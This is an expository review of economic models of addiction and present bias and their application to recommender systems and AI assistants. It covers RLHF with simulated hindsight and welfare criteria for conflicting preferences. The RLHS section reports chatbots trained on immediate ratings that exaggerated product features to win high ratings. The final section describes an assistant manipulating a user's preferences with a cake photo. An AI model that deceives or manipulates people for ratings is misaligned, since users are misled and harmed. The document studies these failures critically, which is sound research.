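The appeal of smoking, a, and its harm, h, appear only in the combination a − βγh. With γ = 1, a smoker with a = 10, h = 4 and β = 1 has the same constant as one with a = 10, h = 8 and β = 0.5. The weight on planned smoking differs between them, so very precise price data could help tell them apart. Gruber and Köszegi describe such a test, which compares responses to price changes at different times in the future, but their estimates were too imprecise to carry it out.

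Even if smokers did not respond before a price rise, that would not prove they ignore the future. Gruber and Köszegi note that if smoking were all or nothing, nobody would quit before the rise, because quitting early would be no easier than quitting later.

The two daily smokers from the beginning of the report make identical purchases at every tax rate, but the same tax can hurt one and help the other. Both see a day without cigarettes as 2 worse than smoking, so a tax worth slightly more than 2 to them makes both stop. The consistent smoker then gains 4 in later health for 6 in discomfort, and is 2 worse off. The present-biased smoker gains 8 in later health for the same discomfort, and is 2 better off.

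Gruber and Köszegi therefore rely on other evidence for present bias. Only 31% of high school seniors who smoked and said they would not be smoking five years later had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to quit were still smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who didn't expect to. Adults who try to quit sometimes punish themselves for smoking. In one study, subjects tore up a dollar bill for each cigarette above their daily limit. A consistent planner might use an aid that makes quitting less unpleasant, but would have no reason to make smoking more unpleasant.

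These findings have other possible explanations. A time-consistent smoker could repeatedly try to quit, hoping that one attempt will turn out to be easy. Gruber and Köszegi doubt this, because smokers would have to learn very slowly how hard quitting is, or the difficulty would have to vary a great deal.

### What the difference means for taxes

In Becker and Murphy's model, the right cigarette tax depends only on the harm smokers do to others. If smokers are present-biased, the tax should also reflect the harm to themselves that they underweight. Gruber and Köszegi value a year of life at about $99,000 and assume that smoking shortens life by 6.1 years, which makes the harm to the smoker $30.45 a pack. That is about 100 times the usual estimates of the harm to others.

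For a sophisticated smoker, their formula for the extra tax is

(1 − β) × harm × [1 − δ(1 − d)(1 + λ)] / [1 − δ(1 − d)(1 + (1 − β)λ)]

where λ is how much an extra unit of stock increases smoking. Suppose β = 0.9 and δ = 1 per month, d = 0.6 and λ = 0.7. The smoker neglects 10% of the harm, or $3.05 a pack. The fraction is 0.32/0.572 = 0.56, which reduces the tax to $1.70. The reduction arises because a sophisticated smoker already smokes a little less to restrain their later selves. With β = 1, the formula gives no extra tax at all.

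The result ranges from $0.33 to $2.89, depending on d and λ. Gruber and Köszegi reject the lowest figure because it implies that smoking would keep falling long after a tax rise, whereas in their data it levelled off quickly. They conclude that the extra tax should be at least about a dollar a pack. The average tax at the time was 65 cents, and an influential estimate of the harm to others, which left out second-hand smoke, was 33 cents.

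Gruber and Köszegi assumed the β behind these figures rather than estimating it from smoking, and they judged smokers' welfare by long-run preferences. But even the present self would benefit from a small tax if the government returned the revenue, because that self would lose almost nothing by smoking slightly less today and would gain from smoking less later. The right tax is higher for naive smokers because they also fail to foresee how much they will smoke. The abstract of *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* goes further, concluding that under realistic conditions self-control problems can plausibly cause severely harmful addictions only in people who are partly unaware of those problems.

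### Cues that change the value of a cigarette, or bypass it

A steady β doesn't explain why someone who has gone all day without a cigarette suddenly wants one in a bar. In *A Cue-Theory of Consumption*, Laibson (2001) starts from experiments in which a cue that has often been paired with a good makes consuming that good more valuable. He builds this effect into a model of rational choice in which a person's preferences change quickly as cues come and go, and it can be worth paying to avoid a cue.

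Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, argue instead that addicts often use a substance by mistake. In their model, a cue can put the person into a "hot" state in which they use the substance whatever their preferences, and past use makes this more likely. They argue this partly from neuroscience, because addictive substances seem to disrupt how the brain forecasts immediate pleasure, so that a person can strongly want something they don't much like. Not all use is a mistake, however, and addicts know about their weakness and try to manage it.

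The two accounts can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a smoker passes a kiosk that triggers a craving. With no cue, abstaining is worth 0 to the smoker and smoking is worth −2. If the cue changes preferences, abstaining beside the kiosk might be worth −5, so the smoker lights up and gets −2. If the cue triggers a mistake, abstaining there is still worth 0, but the smoker lights up anyway and gets −2. In both cases the smoker smokes only at the kiosk, and would take a detour to avoid it if the detour lowered the payoff by less than 2.

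If a friend took the cigarettes away at the kiosk, the smoker would be 3 worse off if their preferences had changed, but 2 better off if they were about to make a mistake. An observer could learn which account is right by asking the smoker, at a calm moment, whether they would like the friend to do this. The answer is informative only if the smoker can predict how they will feel at the kiosk.

To infer the preferences of Bernheim and Rangel's addict, a planner model would have to ignore choices made in the hot state. A Boltzmann choice model can't do this, because it treats every choice as noisy evidence of value. If the smoker passes the kiosk every day, the model would infer from the daily cigarette that he likes smoking.

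### Addiction as a loss of self-control

Another possibility is that the addict makes no mistakes and never changes their mind, but finds the good harder to resist the more they have used it. Gul and Pesendorfer (2007), in *Harmful Addiction*, extend their theory of temptation and menus to cover this case. They call consumption compulsive if the person would have chosen differently had commitment been available, and they call a good addictive if using it leads to more compulsive use later.

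In the burger example from the previous section, abstaining (u = 5, v = 0) can replace the salad and a drug (u = 2) can replace the burger. Someone with little past use might have a v(drug) of 2 and resist. Someone whose past use has raised v(drug) to 4 gives in, and the situation is worth only 2 to them.

A tax makes this person worse off. If it reduces the u of using the drug from 2 to 1.5, the person still uses it, and the situation is worth 1.5. If the tax reduces u to 0, the person abstains but still has to resist a temptation of 4, leaving 5 − 4 = 1. A ban that removed the drug would leave them with 5. These figures assume the tax doesn't make the drug less tempting. Gul and Pesendorfer reach the same conclusion in their full model, where taxes on drugs reduce welfare and prohibition may increase it.

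The modeled addict may also occasionally choose to enter rehab as a form of commitment. Between visits, drug use rises in every period. An observer could mistake this cycle for changing preferences, although the person's underlying preferences stay the same.

| Account | What the addict values | Demand for commitment | Policy it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and Murphy | Smoking, even with the future harm counted | None | Tax only the harm to others |
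| Gruber and Köszegi | Later health, more than today's choice suggests | Yes, if the addict foresees the bias | Tax part of the harm to the smoker too |
| Laibson | Smoking, much more when a cue is present | Sometimes, along with avoiding cues | Fewer cues, but no general reason to withhold the good |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Not necessarily what they use in the hot state | Yes, while calm | Fewer cues and help in avoiding them |
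| Gul and Pesendorfer | Abstaining, with no temptation to resist | Yes, including rehab | A ban may help, but a tax does harm |

The policies for the two cue-based accounts are inferences from how the models work. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, for instance, a higher price can't stop someone already in the hot state from consuming, but it gives them another reason to avoid cues beforehand.

Economists have proposed letting smokers opt in to a higher tax on their own cigarettes. Smokers' choices about the tax could provide better evidence than their purchases. Becker and Murphy's smoker would never accept it, while a present-biased smoker who foresaw their self-control problem might. Gul and Pesendorfer's addict would refuse the tax but might pay for rehab.

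### An experiment with phones

Experiments can separate habit from self-control problems more directly than tax records can. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied how about 2,000 American adults used six major social media platforms in 2020. They tested two interventions, a temporary payment for using social media less and an option for people to limit their own future screen time.

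The payment tests for habit. If past use affects present use, some of the reduction should last after the payment stops; otherwise, people should return to their old level immediately. For example, if θ = 0.4 and people ignore the future, a payment that reduces use by 50 minutes a day would leave it 20 minutes lower in the next period and 8 minutes lower in the one after. Allcott and colleagues found that the effects persisted, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming.

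Letting people limit their own future social media use is a test for self-control problems. A consistent planner has little reason to restrict what they can do tomorrow, but people who could set limits used social media substantially less. Some may have accepted a limit for other reasons, as members of the Midwestern gym did when they signed contracts to exercise less. But the drop in use is harder to explain if people had misunderstood the offer.

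Other evidence from the experiment suggests that people pay little attention to how their habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. Such people differ from both Becker and Murphy's addict and Gruber and Köszegi's sophisticated smoker. People who overlook habit formation wouldn't cut down before an expected price rise, so the test developed for cigarettes would miss their addiction.

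Using a model fitted to these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who spends two hours a day on social media, that would be about 37 minutes. The figure is an average that depends on the model's assumptions about habits and about what people would choose without a self-control problem. It doesn't show which minutes a particular person would rather have spent on something else.

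*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief published in June, uses the same experiment to attribute about a third of social media use to digital addiction. It adds a discussion of policy, but its data are from 2020, and the platforms and how people use them may have changed since then.

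## Inferring what users want from clicks, viewing time and ratings

Allcott and colleagues needed payments and screen-time limits to estimate how much social media use people would rather avoid. A company deciding what to show someone next has much weaker evidence, mainly clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. If it treats this engagement as a measure of what people want, it assumes they choose consistently.

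### A feed that is hard to leave

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask how inferring what users want from their behaviour can go wrong even if a company only wants to make them happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

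In their model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time. As in Peysakhovich's model, the user has an impulsive system and a reflective one, and only the reflective system's values count as the user's own. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive system and the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective system decides whether to stay. Items have an average value of v until the user has had enough, and no value after that. The probability of still wanting more after an item is q. Each item takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere.

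On average, the user gets value from 1/(1 − q) items and then views another p/(1 − p) on impulse. This gives

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective system, like a sophisticated planner, foresees all this and doesn't open the app if the value would be negative. The table shows examples with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items viewed | Value to the user |
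|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.833 | 6 | 6 |
| Harder to leave | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to leave | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 (stays away) |

If the company tested the second and third feeds against the original, viewing would rise by 20% in both cases, although one feed is better for the user and the other is worse. If it kept making the feed harder to leave, viewing would rise to about ten items per session, at which point the feed is worth nothing to the user, and then suddenly drop to zero as people quit.

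The sudden exit depends on users' foresight, which Allcott and colleagues found was only partial. Someone who underestimated p would keep coming back after the value had turned negative, so the company would get no warning.

More data on session lengths would not help. Suppose items are worth 4 to two users. One wants five items on average and stays for one more on impulse (q = 0.8, p = 0.5), while the other wants two and stays for four more (q = 0.5, p = 0.8). Swapping p and q doesn't change the distribution of session lengths, so the two users' records look the same however long the company watches. But a session is worth 14 to the first user and 2 to the second.

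### When engagement is still a good guide

Content that appeals to impulse can still benefit the user, because it may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that v = 2 + p in the original example. Making the feed harder to leave then benefits the user until p reaches 0.55, where a session lasts 6.2 items and is worth 6.5. Beyond that point, sessions lengthen to 14.5 items while their value falls to zero.

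Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement can harm users in only two ways. The chosen content may be harder to leave, or it may hold the user's interest for longer but be worth less per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If no content is very hard to leave and all of it has about the same value per item, engagement is a good guide. For example, suppose p is never above 0.1, v is always between 1.9 and 2.1, and the best feed for the user lasts five items. The feed with the most engagement is then worth at most 1.2 less to the user than the best feed, which is worth about 5.

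To find out whether these conditions hold, a company needs other evidence. Many companies survey users about their satisfaction, but surveys produce far less data than clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the surveys to learn when engagement can be trusted. The first of the two users above grows more satisfied as a session gets longer, while the second eventually grows less satisfied. A company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. If they meant to view five items and viewed nine, p is about 0.8.

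Designers can gather some evidence without asking users anything. If sessions get longer while the number of active users falls, or if many people leave when prompted to take a break, the feed may be hard to leave. If automatic playback increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, people probably watch the gossip more impulsively. These inferences depend on the designer correctly understanding how breaks and automatic playback affect users.

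### Return visits as evidence of value

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, who work at Meta, look at when people come back instead of how long they stay. They assume that a session can prompt further visits in two ways. An impulsive urge to return is strong at first but fades quickly, while the effect of a worthwhile session lasts longer. The rate of visits at any time is

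μ + Σ [a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s)]

where μ is the rate without any earlier sessions, the sum runs over all earlier sessions, and s is the time since each one. A session directly prompts a₁ further visits on average through impulse and a₂ through value. These effects fade at rates b₁ and b₂, with b₁ larger than b₂.

Suppose a₁ and a₂ are both 0.25, b₁ is 4 per day and b₂ is 1 per day. Immediately after a session, impulse adds 1 visit per day to the rate and value adds 0.25. A day later, impulse adds 0.02 and value adds 0.09. A visit that the session prompts within minutes is probably impulsive, but a visit it prompts a day later is about five times as likely to reflect value as impulse.

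The numbers a₁ and a₂ depend on what the person saw. The service describes each item by a list of known features, and each user has two unknown sets of tastes for those features, one impulsive and one reflective. The algorithm searches for the tastes, fading rates and μ that make the recorded visit times most probable. It then ranks items by the reflective tastes alone.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will determine all of these numbers if the two effects fade at different rates, the sessions cover the full range of features, and what the service shows does not depend on when the user visited before. Many real services would violate the last condition because they choose content partly based on a user's past activity.

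Even if the conditions hold, the proof only separates a fast effect from a slow one. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the slow effect represents value. They cite evidence that people tend to stay with services they find useful, but they leave long-term addiction out of the model. The algorithm could therefore count the slow effect of a habit, like the one the phone experiment pointed to, as value.

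Treating a fall in visits as a sign of dissatisfaction can also be a mistake. Someone who finds a job through a website has a good reason not to return. In the model of *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), good recommendations make visits more frequent, but heavy use depletes the user's interest, so a fall in visits can mean that the person has had too much of something they value.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the algorithm only on data simulated from their own model. Ranking by the estimated reflective tastes achieved the highest possible value. Ranking by both sets of tastes together, which stood in for ranking by engagement, achieved only about half as much when the two sets conflicted even slightly. The algorithm estimated the tastes very poorly when both effects faded at the same rate, and better as the rates moved apart. That comparison used about a million sessions for a single user,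 which would take 280 years at ten visits a day. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users, but this would hide differences in what those users value.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

A company can also ask people directly about what it shows them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

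Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than recent tweets. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated above a random recent one about 52% of the time. Among political tweets, users rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower, so one of its choices would be rated higher only about 45% of the time. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

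The political tweets the algorithm chose were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all topics, the tweets it chose expressed more hostility towards the other political side and made readers feel angrier, but also slightly happier. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and a misleading one for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but they were less partisan almost entirely because fewer came from the other side. They were just as hostile towards that side as the algorithm's selection. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore reinforce their existing views. However, a real service would have far more tweets to choose from and might find civil ones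 from the other side.

The study doesn't show that impulse explains the gap between engagement and ratings. People may also give answers they think reflect well on them, or may want to keep up with news they dislike. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study covers only one point in time. Milli and colleagues note that services rarely get direct statements of what users want, such as survey answers or clicks on "do not recommend", so they still rank mainly by engagement.

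### Ratings given before the consequences

Companies also use ratings to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the type of answer they prefer more likely. They usually judge an answer before acting on it, so they have to predict how useful it will be. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the answer can influence this prediction. A chatbot that exaggerates what a television can do may get a high rating from a customer who will later regret buying it. As far as Liang, Hu and colleagues know, companies train shopping assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus, on immediate ratings.

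Their alternative is to simulate what happens next and show raters the result before they give a rating. They tested this in an imaginary shop, where a customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and chooses between three products. Only the chatbot can see all the products' features. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Any other purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scores 0.8.

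The researchers trained two small language models as chatbots, while a larger model played the customers, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. After one version of training on immediate ratings, satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average purchase score was −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. When the ratings were given after the simulated outcomes instead, satisfaction fell to 0.41 and the purchase score rose to 0.18. The purchase score was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own smaller model simulated the outcomes, which it did less accurately.

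Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one chatbot or the other. After deciding whether to buy, people rated the chatbot, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
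| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

These effects are large, but the shop suits the method unusually well. The researchers assigned each customer a single requirement, which a product either meets or doesn't, so hindsight mostly reveals whether the chatbot told the truth. Checking the chatbot's claims against the list of features might work as well, and the experiment doesn't show whether hindsight adds anything beyond that. The consequences of advice about a career or a medical treatment are much harder to simulate, and Liang and colleagues accept that complex situations will need a more adaptive simulation.

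They argue that errors in the simulation are less dangerous than errors in a rater's forecast, because the chatbot can't influence a simulation that never sees its answers. But such errors can still train the chatbot to give bad advice. If the simulator always assumed that cheap televisions last ten years, training would favour recommending them.

The simulation must also run for enough steps. Liang and colleagues prove that, when each step's reward is between 0 and 1, stopping after N steps changes the difference in value between two courses of action by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this limit is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty.

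The proof assumes exponential discounting, so it doesn't cover people whose preferences change over time. Hindsight can correct a customer's mistaken belief about a television. But someone who stays up late watching videos may already know how tired they will be, and still rate the evening highly that night and badly the next morning.

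## Which of a person's conflicting preferences should count

Even if a planner model correctly predicts both ratings of the late evening of videos, that doesn't settle which rating an assistant should try to raise. The answer depends on what is good for a person whose earlier and later selves disagree.

Suppose an assistant orders someone's food, and tonight's dessert is either cake or fruit. Compared with fruit, cake brings 6 more units of pleasure tonight and 8 more units of discomfort tomorrow. The person has β = 1/2 and δ = 1, and the assistant knows all of this. The person asks for fruit in the morning but for cake at dinner.

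| Point of view | Value of cake compared with fruit |
|---|---|
| This morning | (6 − 8)/2 = −1 |
| Tonight | 6 − 8/2 = +2 |
| Tomorrow | −8 |
| No present bias (β = 1) | 6 − 8 = −2 |

### Judging by the long run

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, argue for using "long-run utility", the person's utility as seen from an earlier date. The present-bias parameter β doesn't affect rankings made in advance, so this criterion is equivalent to setting β to 1, and under it the assistant orders fruit.

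The argument assumes that all the selves agree on the 6 and the 8 and differ only in the weights they use. It also assumes that the extra weight on tonight should not count, because the person gives it to whatever is immediate and thinks it excessive at any other time. If both assumptions hold, β is an error and the assistant should correct for it.

Evans and colleagues take a similar step when they say that Alice, who ends up in the donut shop, prefers the café, meaning that the café has the higher undiscounted utility. Their criterion removes ordinary impatience as well as present bias. This makes no difference when the choice is about dessert, but it could when the choice is about a pension. With a discount factor δ of 0.95 per year, a benefit thirty years away has a weight of 0.21 under the long-run criterion and 1 under theirs.

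Both approaches can be criticised for favouring what a person wants when planning dinner over what they want when eating it. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes this disagreement, which choices alone can't settle. Some would trust the earlier choice because distance protects it from lapses of self-control. Others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and intellectualise it too much beforehand.

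Suppose the person has no present bias, but in the morning they imagine the cake will bring only 6 in pleasure, when it will bring 9. They ask for fruit in the morning because 6 − 8 is negative, and for cake at dinner because 9 − 8 is positive. These are the same two requests as before, but now the person is worse off with fruit.

O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a criterion for deciding which of a person's conflicting preferences should count. They recommend stating which criterion an analysis uses and checking whether its conclusions hold under others. They expect long-run utility to prevail as the best single criterion, partly because it often agrees with approaches that count every self.

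### Counting every self

The Pareto criterion, applied to a person's selves at different times, counts a change as an improvement only if it makes at least one self better off and none worse off. It can't rank cake and fruit, because tonight's self wants the cake and the other selves don't. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla (2004), in *Time-Inconsistency and Welfare*, quote O'Donoghue and Rabin's complaint that the criterion often fails to rank two plans even when nearly all the selves much prefer one of them.

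However, the selves may agree when a single choice applies to every day. Suppose the choice is between cake every evening and fruit every evening for ten days. On the first evening, the person values that night's cake at +2 and each of the nine later cakes at −1, so they prefer the fruit plan by 7. On later evenings, the cake plan would also have them suffering from the previous night's cake, so they prefer the fruit plan even on the last evening.

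*Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) shows that judging by the earliest self's preferences is consistent with a Pareto criterion once there are enough selves, and in some applications three are enough. An assistant that counted every self could therefore propose a standing order for fruit. But it could not justify refusing a single exception tonight, because the refusal would make tonight's self worse off.

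Another solution is to compensate the self who loses. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla propose that new smokers could buy a licence that commits them to a cigarette tax later in life. The later self would get back the cost of the tax as a fixed payment, and so would be no worse off, while the earlier self would gain some control over how much the later self smokes.

The assistant could offer a similar deal in the morning. The person does a chore worth −1 to them now and in return gets a film worth 2.5 tonight, if they eat fruit for dessert. Tonight's self gets 2.5 from the film instead of 2 from the cake, and tomorrow's self avoids the discomfort. The morning self gains −1 + 1 + 2.5/2 = 1.25. But naive people would see no need for such a deal, and someone has to enforce it.

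The Pareto criterion also needs an assumption about how later selves view the past. The −8 in the table leaves out any value the person places on last night's pleasure. Bernheim and Rangel point out that no choice can test the assumption, because nobody can choose what they have already consumed. The usual assumption, that later selves care nothing about the past, has an odd consequence: a plan that saves everything for the last day can't be improved on, even for someone with no present bias, because any change would hurt the last self.

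### Counting only unambiguous choices

Bernheim and Rangel's own rule compares choices instead of selves. One option is better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Someone who plans to have a salad and then eats a burger has chosen each over the other, so the rule can't rank them. It can't rank the cake and the fruit either. Under this rule, the assistant could reject a third dessert that the person never picks when fruit is available, but it would have no reason to override either request.

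The rule may give no ranking even when the morning and evening selves agree. Suppose the cake causes 14 in discomfort instead of 8. The person now prefers fruit both in the morning, when cake is worth (6 − 14)/2 = −4 relative to fruit, and at dinner, when it is worth 6 − 14/2 = −1. Suppose there is also a pudding that brings 9.5 more in pleasure than fruit tonight and 18 more in discomfort tomorrow. In the morning, the person can either order the cake or leave the choice between fruit and pudding until dinner. A sophisticated person knows that at dinner they would choose the pudding, because 9.5 − 18/2 = +0.5. In the morning the pudding is worth (9.5 − 18)/2 = −4.25, which is worse than the cake, so they order the cake. Because they chose cake when fruit was available, the rule can't rank fruit above cake.

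In the β and δ model, with utilities of zero or more, Bernheim and Rangel prove that plan x is better than plan y exactly when

value of x with weights 1, βδ, (βδ)², ... > value of y with weights 1, βδ, βδ², ...

where both values are as of the first period. If a period is a day, β = 0.95 and δ = 1, a benefit a year away adds less than a hundred-millionth of its size to the left side. The rule may therefore be useful for short delays but not for retirement saving.

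Bernheim and Rangel suggest making the rule more decisive by leaving out some choices, such as those a person makes while misunderstanding the options. If the person asked for cake while wrongly believing it contained no coffee, only the request for fruit would count. They apply the same reasoning to choices that drug cues trigger. But misunderstanding is not a reason to leave out the choice of someone who knows what is in the cake and wants it anyway.

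They also consider counting only choices that settle a whole plan at once. When someone divides money over a lifetime, this leaves only the plan the first self likes best, which is close to the long-run criterion if the first period is short. The first self prevails because later selves can't choose between plans that differ in what has already happened. The cake and the fruit don't differ in that way, so the evening self can still choose between them and the conflict remains.

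### Whether there is a consistent preference to find

Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen without making mistakes. They observe that irrelevant details, such as which food is at the front of a cafeteria counter, affect choices, and they attribute this to limited attention, information, reasoning or self-control. They assume that without these limits the person would have consistent preferences, and they take satisfying those preferences as the goal. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

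Infante and colleagues reject the assumption of consistency. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect knowledge, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still have no answer to how much enjoyment a given improvement in health is worth. If so, he can take whichever dessert is more prominent without making a mistake. Requiring him to rank them would only force him to invent a preference, which would tell us little about Joe.

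If Infante and colleagues are right, an algorithm that infers utilities and β may produce a ranking of cake and fruit that the person doesn't have. They also doubt that a reflective system can supply consistent preferences by itself. Peysakhovich treats the values of such a system as the person's real goals. In theories that divide the mind into a reflective and an automatic system, the reflective one evolved later and may mainly support the automatic one.

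They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. They also accept that a model with two conflicting systems may fit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Someone who asks for fruit every morning and always regrets the cake the next day seems closer to that drug user than to Joe.

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions three criticisms that he finds in Infante and colleagues' paper: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policy, instead of trying to satisfy them, should make it easier for people to choose. According to Infante and colleagues, however, his earlier book already allowed that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel's rule avoids this difficulty because it doesn't need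 a complete ranking, but it gives no guidance where the ranking has gaps.

An assistant that aimed only to make choosing easier would mention that the cake contains coffee and then bring whatever the person asked for. But the person also made a choice in the morning, and may have asked the assistant to ignore later requests.

### Asking the person to decide

Suppose the person did tell the assistant in the morning to order fruit, no matter what they asked for at dinner. The person has then authorized the assistant to refuse the cake, so the assistant seems not to need a theory of welfare.

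Bernheim and Rangel object that a choice about which choice should count is itself another choice. The person makes it before dinner, at the same distance from the cake as when they asked for fruit, so it can't show that distance improves judgment. If the assistant asked at dinner instead, the person might well say that the request for cake should count.

Plans made in advance can also be biased. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The assistant could ask before and after meals, and act only on an instruction that stays the same. This would reduce the effect of passing hunger, but not the effect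 of any bias that affects all advance choices.

Like the gym contracts, a standing order for fruit is weak evidence of what someone wants on reflection. It may mean only that they expect to want fruit. In an example by O'Donoghue and Rabin, people who keep buying snacks in small packs, even though large ones are cheaper, may simply expect each time that they won't want much.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as basic when describing people's values, learning about them or deciding what an AI system should do. An assistant that took this view might ask for the reasons behind the two requests. If the person wanted fruit to sleep well before an interview, that reason still applies at dinner, but if they wanted it for a diet they have since given up, the reason no longer applies. However, a person who knows all their reasons may still be unable to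 weigh them, as SuperReasoner was.

### When the assistant can change the preference

In the examples above, the person's preference changes between morning and dinner without the assistant's influence. But the assistant could change it, for instance by sending a photo of the cake at six o'clock. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the standard decision problem to cover such cases by letting the person's reward function change over time, partly because of what the AI system does. Different reward functions can give the same event different values.

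The paper shows that existing alignment methods may systematically reward questionable influence in these situations. For example, suppose the person would rate fruit at 4 and cake at 3 tonight without the photo, but would rate cake at 7 after seeing it. An assistant that maximises tonight's rating sends the photo. One that maximises value by the morning's reward function doesn't, but it may have reason to put the person off cake. It would also keep serving the old preferences after a change the person welcomed, such as learning to enjoy vegetables.

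The paper compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. For example, an assistant that avoided any chance of influencing the person's tastes could hardly suggest a dessert.
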